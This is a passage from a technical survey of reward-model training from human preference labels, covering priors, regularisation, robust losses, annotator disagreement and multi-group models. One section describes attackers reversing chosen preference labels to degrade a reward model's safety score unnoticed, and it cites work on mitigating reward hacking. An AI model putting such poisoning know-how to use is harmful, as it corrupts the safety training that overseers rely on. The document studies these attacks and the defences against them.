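Capping label weights also increases the number of labels needed to learn an abrupt change. With a correlation of 0.95 and a cap of 0.2, it would take 49 unanimous doctors to reverse the estimated lead, compared with 20 under Bradley-Terry. The caps of 0.65 to 0.85 that Bukharin and colleagues used for language models leave the number at 20, because a label's weight when the scores are equal is only 0.5, below those caps.

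### Bounded norms in kernel-based preference learning

Researchers who study preference learning with kernels state their smoothness assumption explicitly. Kayal and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the RKHS of a known kernel, with norm at most a constant B. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) assume that the reward at each step of a task has norm at most 1. They learn this reward from comparisons of whole attempts, with a penalty tuned to keep the estimate's norm small.

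These papers bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best choice over all rounds. Kayal and colleagues prove a bound of order √(Γ(T)T) for T comparisons, where Γ(T) measures how much the data could reveal about a function under the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T. *UBP2* (2026), which models the reward in reinforcement learning with a Gaussian process, gives bounds that worsen as the input dimension increases.

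Such guarantees depend heavily on smoothness. Pavlovic and colleagues cover Matérn kernels, which have an adjustable smoothness ν. If ν equals the input dimension, their bound on the average regret halves when the number of comparisons grows 64-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ν is a quarter of the dimension, halving the bound takes about a billion times as many comparisons.

Kayal and colleagues say that membership in an RKHS is a very general assumption, because the spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, object that such models may be too restrictive in practice. Both descriptions are fair, since the kernel's space can be broad while the bound on the norm is strict. In the medical example, the smoothest function with leads of +1 and −1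 has a norm of 1.4 if the correlation is 0, but 6.3 if it is 0.95. With a norm of at most 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the two leads could differ by no more than 0.32, so the bound would rule out the doctor's view in advance.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace the RKHS with a general class of bounded functions, so their theory doesn't need a kernel. They must still choose the class in advance and assume that it contains the true reward. Their regret bound grows with the complexity of the class.

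### Weight decay and early stopping

Neural reward models are usually trained without an RKHS penalty. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team maximised the plain Bradley-Terry likelihood and found that one pass over the data worked best. *RLBFF* (2025) also stops after one pass because reward models are known to overfit after that. *RewardBench 2* (2025) says one pass is common practice but cites recent work with strong results from two or more passes. Stopping early limits how far the scores move, as does weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step.

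When a developer trains only the final linear layer, a squared penalty on its weights corresponds to a prior with the linear kernel discussed earlier. This correspondence fails when the whole network is trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if training on all the data at every step converges, the result satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the original loss under a cap on the largest weight. The cap is one over the decay factor, so a decay factor of 0.1 gives a cap of 10, far above the typical size of a language model's weights. Read as a prior, this constraint is flat up to the cap, so it does not favour small weights over moderate ones.

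D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) go further in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, concluding that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. In language models trained for about one pass over the data, they find it lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. In any case, the default weight decay for reward models in the Hugging Face library is zero.

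Early stopping is a better substitute. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent in very small steps with a squared penalty. Stopping at time t gives an expected error at most 1.69 times that of a penalty with weight 1/t. Both methods learn well-supported patterns first and largely leave out weakly supported ones. If the data have strength s in some direction of weight space, the penalised fit recovers a share st/(1 + st) of what an unpenalised fit would learn there, and early stopping recovers 1 − exp(−st). At st = 0.1 the shares are 9% and 10%, and at st = 1 they are 50% and 63%.

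Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, extend the comparison to neural networks. They penalise the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. For a very wide network with squared loss, this gives kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which treats two inputs as similar if the same small changes in the weights move both outputs. Kernel regression's prediction is the posterior mean under a Gaussian process prior with that kernel. In their experiments the penalty performed about as well as early stopping, which can resist a good deal of label noise. They report that an image classifier reached 84% accuracy with 60% of its training labels corrupted when training was stopped early.

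Like R3M, their second method gives each training example an extra variable to absorb errors. But it has no absolute-value penalty on these variables, and training leads to the same kernel regression as before. That solution corresponds to Gaussian noise, so an outlier's pull still grows with its residual. Giving each label its own correction therefore doesn't by itself make a method robust to outliers.

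These results are only a rough guide to reward models, because reward models use the logistic loss and their internal representations may change during training. If the approximation holds, the kernel comes from the network's architecture and earlier training, and no developer has chosen how similar patients and doctors should be. When training makes a single pass through the data, each label's weight depends on the model's scores when training reaches that label, so a robust loss may discount a label that agrees with the finished model.

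### Reward models with other priors

Some reward models have an explicit prior, though often a different one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks attempts at software tasks, fits Bradley-Terry scores with a squared penalty on each score. This corresponds to independent Gaussian priors, with no kernel to make similar attempts score alike. The Gaussian in the "Gaussian reward model" of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes noise in how people value each output, not a prior on the reward function.

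Hong and colleagues put a uniform prior directly on the probability that a person chooses one output over the other. At full weight, this prior and one observed choice give an estimated probability of 2/3, or a lead of 0.69. The prior's weight shrinks as more example preferences accompany the pair, and at one sixteenth of full weight the estimate is 94%. These examples show the model which criterion to apply, and increasing their number raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%. A doctor's preferences could then serve as examples of a separate criterion instead of being treated as outliers from the patients' criterion.

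Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from features that can only add to it:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Here θ measures how strongly each feature is present in an output, and Φ gives the features' weights, which are the same for all outputs. Both have Gamma priors, which allow only positive values and can favour values near zero. Under this prior, a reward is therefore the sum of a few positive contributions, and a flaw can lower it only by reducing those contributions. The prior contains no explicit assumption that similar outputs have similar rewards.

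Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 labels. Their prior raised accuracy on held-out labels from 68.8% to 74.2%, and on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%. InfoRM, a competing method that compresses the model's internal representation, reached 71.6% on the held-out labels and 71.2% on RewardBench. The prior improved an already strong 8-billion-parameter model less, raising its RewardBench score from 93.1% to 93.6%.

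They also trained on noisy labels. With 40% noise, their model improved on the standard one by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as a standard model trained with 10% to 20% noise. Both models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the improvement did not come from a noise model that discounts outliers. It may not have come from the prior alone, because the new model also has a different final layer and samples its features at random during training. Still, the result shows that changing how a reward model represents rewards can make it more tolerant of bad labels.

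### Using a prior without believing it

A developer could accept all these doubts and still use a Gaussian process prior. When each pair has only one label, the developer has to assume something about how the pairs are related, and the model may predict well even if that assumption is false.

Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation has a meaning even for someone who doesn't believe the prior. For noiseless data, it equals the largest error that kernel interpolation can make on any function with a norm of 1, and this error bound scales with the norm. In the medical example with a correlation of 0.95, the patients' lead alone predicts a lead of 0.95 for doctors, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the doctors' true lead is −1, the function's norm is at least 6.3, so the bound widens to 1.97, just above the actual error of 1.95. The bound still holds, but only for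 someone who knew the norm might be that large.

This defence changes the argument for discounting. If nobody believes the prior, nobody considers the MAP estimate the most probable reward function, and the case for using it rests on how well it predicts.

Held-out labels can test that. In the medical example, the two Laplace estimates of the doctors' lead, −1 and 0.76, imply that 27% and 68% of doctors, respectively, will choose the plain answer. If one of these figures is right, eight or nine fresh labels from doctors would on average favour it by 20 to 1. Testing the shape of the noise takes many more labels, about 500 to distinguish logistic from Laplace noise in the earlier example.

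A random test set can hide errors about small groups. If doctors supply 2% of the labels in it, predicting their choices wrongly lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A developer should instead hold out whole groups of users or kinds of prompt, especially those where the kernel implies strong agreement with the rest of the data, and compare the predicted choice probabilities with how often annotators chose each response. Even this test cannot detect a mistake that most annotators make, because the held-out labels will contain it too.

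## Whether labels that contradict the model are errors, disagreements or attacks

Held-out labels show how often people choose each output, but not why. An annotator who contradicts the reward model may have made a mistake, may want something different from most people, or may be trying to corrupt the model. All three can produce the same label, but the noise models behind the robust losses describe only mistakes.

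### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagree, using two data sets that record several judgements of each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

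These rates alone don't rule out random error. If each of four annotators independently picked the worse answer 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each data set and attributed each to one or more of ten causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
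|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified request influenced over 75% of disagreements. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators can reasonably differ over which answer is better. Of the ten causes of disagreement, only errors in an answer clearly involve facts that an annotator could get wrong.

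With 50 pairs per data set, these percentages have standard errors of up to seven points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. Their ten causes don't include careless clicks, so a misclick on two answers of different lengths would probably count as a disagreement about length. The study is therefore good evidence that diverging pairs usually contain something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that the dissenters meant what they recorded.

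Ordinary reward models handle pairs that divide annotators badly even without extra discounting. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each data set. One model, trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they had significant preferences on both sides.

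They also measured how often a diverging pair had a smaller score gap than a pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2 for Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels, and 44% and 49% for those trained on every annotator's label. A developer therefore can't recognise a divisive pair from a small margin.

### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of a large group choose A over B and nothing else constrains the scores. The Bradley-Terry estimate of A's lead is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which predicts that 70% of people will choose A.

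Now cap the slope of the loss at 0.2, as R3M does with that penalty. The labels for B reach the cap, so the two sides balance when

0.7 σ(−m) = 0.3 × 0.2.

This gives a lead of 2.37 and predicts that 91% will choose A. Under the flip model with rate ε, the lead instead satisfies

σ(m) = (0.7 − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

| Treatment of the labels | Estimated lead of A | Implied share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
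| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 70% |
| Slope capped at 0.65 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Slope capped at 0.2 | 2.37 | 91% |
| 10% assumed flips | 1.10 | 75% |
| 20% assumed flips | 1.61 | 83% |
| 30% assumed flips | infinite | 100% |

The data are the same in every row, and they can't show which flip rate is right. A developer who sets the rate to 30% has assumed that every dissenter made a mistake. A low cap has a similar effect without any explicit assumption about errors. With a cap of 0.2, even a 51/49 split becomes a predicted 81%. The milder caps that Bukharin and colleagues used for language models would keep the prediction for the 70/30 pair at 72% or less.

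Reinforcement learning can magnify the difference. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(A's lead / penalty weight). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.5, the trained model gives A 84% of the time with a lead of 0.85, and 99% of the time with a lead of 2.37. With the larger lead, it gives B only about 1% of the time, although 30% of people chose B.

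Asking the same people again would help distinguish lasting preferences from random errors. If everyone prefers A and 30% of labels are random flips, those who chose B will choose it again only 30% of the time. If a quarter of people prefer B and 10% of labels are flips, those who chose B will choose it again 70% of the time. If 30% of people prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, they will always choose it again. Repeated labels would not, however, reveal a misunderstanding that an annotator repeats.

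### Gains from removing suspicious labels

Preference data surely contain some errors, and several experiments suggest that removing suspicious labels helps. An AI judge agreed less often with the labels that R3M corrected, and removing the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged improved every method Fujisawa and colleagues tested.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four data sets. After applying each method, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. One method used six public reward models to check each label and acted on it if more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. Another trained eight reward models on the data set itself and acted on the labels with the lowest average margins. A third ignored the labels and kept a diverse set of 6,000 prompts.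 The table gives average scores.

| Treatment | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Outvoted labels removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outvoted labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Lowest margins removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Diverse prompts kept | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

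Removing outvoted labels raised the score on all four data sets. If these labels were the reverse of the right ones, reversing them should have worked at least as well, because it would have corrected the data. But reversing them left three of the four scores lower than with no cleaning. Many of the outvoted pairs may have had no clearly better answer, so neither label was much use.

Removing the labels with the lowest margins is the most similar of these treatments to using a robust loss. It helped on three of the four data sets, though barely on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li chose what share to remove, between 10% and 40%, based on the results. Keeping diverse prompts did better on all four without examining the labels, so an improvement after removing suspicious labels is not enough to show that those labels were wrong.

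The scores are also inconsistent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that contradicted all six reward models lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing a larger set that included those labels raised it to 8.48. The scores also came from a reward model, so part of the gain may reflect preferences it shares with the six models used to select the labels.

### What an AI judge cannot show

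An AI judge's disagreement with a label shows that the label is unusual by the judge's standards. To show that the label is an error, the judge would also have to detect when people can reasonably differ, and Zhang and colleagues found that a common judging method does this poorly. In MultiPref, the method declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6% respectively.

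The judge also consistently favoured compliance over refusal. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. An annotator who thought refusal was right would often look mistaken by this measure. In another benchmark, researchers examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive. On six of them, one of the competing systems asked the user to clarify the request, and its answer lost in five of those six cases.

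Unanimity among AI judges is a useful sign that a pair is clear, but unanimous judges can still contradict a human consensus. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) took three AI verdicts on each pair of corrected sentences and asked four people to check 50 pairs with unanimous verdicts and 50 with split ones. Where the people reached a consensus, unanimous verdicts matched it in 77.4% of cases and split verdicts in 57.9%. A developer who treated unanimous verdicts as the truth would have marked a human consensus as an error more than one time in five. The task was grammar correction, which should leave less room for taste than open-ended conversation.

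### Noise that averages out and noise that doesn't

More data corrects for the random choices that the Bradley-Terry model expects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested how well it does so, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled either without noise or with random choices that reversed 33.6% of the labels. In both cases, the best reward that the smaller models helped select grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), apart from a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it.

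Training with the ordinary logistic loss coped with a third of the labels being reversed, without any discounting. The test was favourable because the noise followed exactly the model that the loss assumes. The similar fits describe the shape of the growth but not its level, so noise may still have slowed learning. The researchers suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

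Collecting more data does not remove systematic errors. Suppose 62% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a lead of 0.5. The standard error of this share is about five percentage points with 100 independent labels and about half a point with 10,000. But if a fifth of the annotators always pick B because it is shorter, the recorded share for A will be close to 50%, and more labels will only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise.

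Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error using a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on Anthropic's HH data. In some runs they reversed labels at random, and in others they reversed labels selected by length so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table gives accuracy on test pairs for DPO and for Dr. DPO, the variant whose weights fall to zero for extreme outliers.

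| Labels reversed | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr. DPO was ahead at every error rate when the errors were random. When the errors depended on length, it was well ahead at 10%, but from 20% onwards it did worse than DPO and slightly worse than guessing. DPO dropped at 10% and partly recovered at 20%, which suggests that individual figures are noisy, but Dr. DPO declined steadily.

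The 70/30 calculation suggests why. Discounting favours whichever answer most labels support, right or wrong. Suppose biased annotators reduce the share of labels for the better answer to 40% on one kind of pair. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 40% of people will choose the better answer, while a loss capped at 0.2 predicts 13% because it discounts the correct labels as outliers.

The same paper proposes GAPO, which makes a small change to the model that lowers the average margin in a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. A label's weight therefore doesn't depend on its margin alone. With 20% length-dependent errors, GAPO reached 58.3%, ahead of both other methods, but at 40% it only tied with DPO. In a separate run with 20% random errors, about 70% of the labels in the fifth that GAPO discounted most were still correct.

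A filter can also miss errors on pairs with small margins. When the margin is near zero, neither choice looks like an outlier, so discounting outliers offers no protection. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, a method that identifies labels that fit the reward model badly, on simulated robots. For the HalfCheetah robot, reversing 30% of labels at random gave a final return of 473, while reversing the same share on the pairs where the reward model was least certain gave 182. At 40%, the returns were 309 and 2, respectively. For the Walker robot, however, random errors did more harm at every rate up to 30%.

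Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no noise filter. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah settings, 37% of the Walker settings and 44% of the settings for a four-legged robot. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first about 25% of the time, so RIME did poorly only on HalfCheetah.

Structured errors can also be less harmful than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs. Training on its labels gave a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. The model mostly confused nearly identical images, where a wrong choice matters little. The harm therefore depends on where errors fall as well as how common they are.

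### Labels chosen by an attacker

The Bayesian argument multiplies the probabilities of individual labels, which assumes that their errors are independent once the scores are known. If an attacker reverses a hundred labels for one purpose, the errors all result from one decision, but the likelihood treats them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. An attacker can also choose labels that look plausible. Li and colleagues simulated this by reversing the labels that RIME would rate least suspicious. These reversals did more damage than random ones at all four rates for HalfCheetah and at three of four for the four-legged robot, but less for Walker.

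Harm of this kind may not show up in overall accuracy. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of targeted label changes could substantially lower a reward model's safety score with little effect on its general chat score. Removing a small set of pairs that contributed little or negatively to safety raised the safety score.

Contamination guarantees require no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) suppose in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that an attacker inspects the data and then alters up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the outputs themselves. Their method fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. It keeps the share 1 − ε of labels most probable under the current fit, refits the model to them, and repeats until the fit stops improving.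 It then trains a policy with an algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

The guarantee limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of a target policy, whatever the attacker does within the allowance. Extra data can't reduce this limit to zero while the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. The limit shrinks as ε falls, and how fast depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. If ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, the limit falls about 40-fold under the strongest coverage assumption, and 10-fold or about 3-fold under two other coverage assumptions. The proofs also require rewards and the effects of actions to be linear in known features, and the developer must supply ε.

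Trimming, like the other methods, can remove a real minority. If ε is 20%, it discards two thirds of the dissenting labels from the 70/30 pair, leaving 70 for A and 10 for B. The estimated lead rises from 0.85 to 1.95, and the predicted share choosing A rises to 87.5%.

On a single pair, even the threat of an attack doesn't justify trimming. If 70% of the labels favor one output and an attacker altered 20% of all the labels, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The plain estimate of 70% is then wrong by at most 20 percentage points, while the trimmed estimate can be wrong by 37.5. Trimming is useful when altered comparisons can have a large effect on the model through their features, as with outputs whose representations are far apart. It is meant to limit the worst-case error, and it provides no evidence that the discarded labels came from an attacker.

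### Modelling more than one preference

If many contradicting labels are disagreements, a reward model could represent the disagreement instead of discounting one side. For example, Zhang and colleagues train a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so that the difference between two answers' rewards is Gaussian. They divide the possible differences into ties, slight preferences and significant preferences, and fit the predicted share of each to the annotators' labels.

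A vote count doesn't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and the strength of preference for A over B has a standard deviation of 1 across people. With a threshold of 1.5 for a significant preference, 16% significantly prefer A and 2% significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3 and the vote is unchanged, the shares are 51% and 15%. Most people in the first case hardly mind which answer they get, while in the second a sizeable minority strongly prefers B.

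On MultiPref, this model's score for each pair combined the difference in means with the predicted spread. It scored a pair on which annotators diverged lower than one on which they agreed 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the score gap of a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. The two models predicted individual annotators' choices about equally well, at 66.4% and 66.3%. A second version, which predicts the whole distribution of ratings, reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted individual choices slightly less accurately than the Bradley-Terry model. Both versions are far from reliable at detecting disagreement, but the first shows that a model can learn something about it without predicting choices less accurately.

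A mixture of experts combines several reward functions in one model. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to simulated robots with labels from 100 crowd workers. Policies trained with four experts averaged 84.3 on six movement tasks, compared with 77.4 with one expert in the same design. With labels from only ten workers, the two designs performed almost equally. The gap widened as more workers took part, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. This suggests that the extra experts help with differences between people as well as random errors.

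Yuan and colleagues also tested an adaptation of RIME, which filters out suspect labels. It raised the average on the movement tasks from 60.7, for a simple reward model without a filter, to 67.3, but made almost no difference on five manipulation tasks (62.5 with the filter, 62.7 without). They attribute the lack of improvement to the filter flagging labels that reflected real ambiguity instead of mistakes. The filter was more useful when they added random flips to the movement data. Each additional 10% of flips lowered RIME's score by about 2.5 points, the four-expert model's by 3.4 and the one-expert model's by 6.8.

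The mixture still can't represent two people who disagree about the same pair. It combines its experts based on the robot's behaviour, with no information about who is judging, so each behaviour gets one score. In the earlier medical example, it could learn different standards for patients and doctors only if the prompts revealed which of them was asking.

Grouping annotators helps show why someone disagrees with the model, because a consistent record is better evidence of the reason than a single contradicting label. Suppose a doctor makes five choices, and a model of patients gives each a probability of 30% while a model of doctors gives each 70%. The five choices together are 69 times as likely under the doctors' model. A method such as RE-PO, which estimates one reliability for each annotator, compares the choices with only one model. It would treat this doctor as unreliable and, if the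 estimated reliability fell below one half, would count the doctor's choices as evidence for the opposite answers.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method that learns groups of people and their reward models together. PREC assigns each person to the group whose model best explains all of that person's labels, then retrains each group's model mainly on its own members' labels. Each model also learns a little from everyone else's labels, which makes small groups more stable.

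In tests of PREC, 30 simulated users each marked 50 or 100 short robot movements as good or bad. With users sorted into three or five groups and no label noise, the resulting policies satisfied users better than policies from one shared model or a separate model for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. These advantages largely persisted when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Pooling similar users' labels thus reduced the effect of random errors without treating other groups' preferences as errors.

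The simulated users differed only in how they weighed three measurable features, which makes them easier to group than real people. Grouping also requires several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. Without that record, a developer cannot tell one person who consistently disagrees from many people who each made one mistake.
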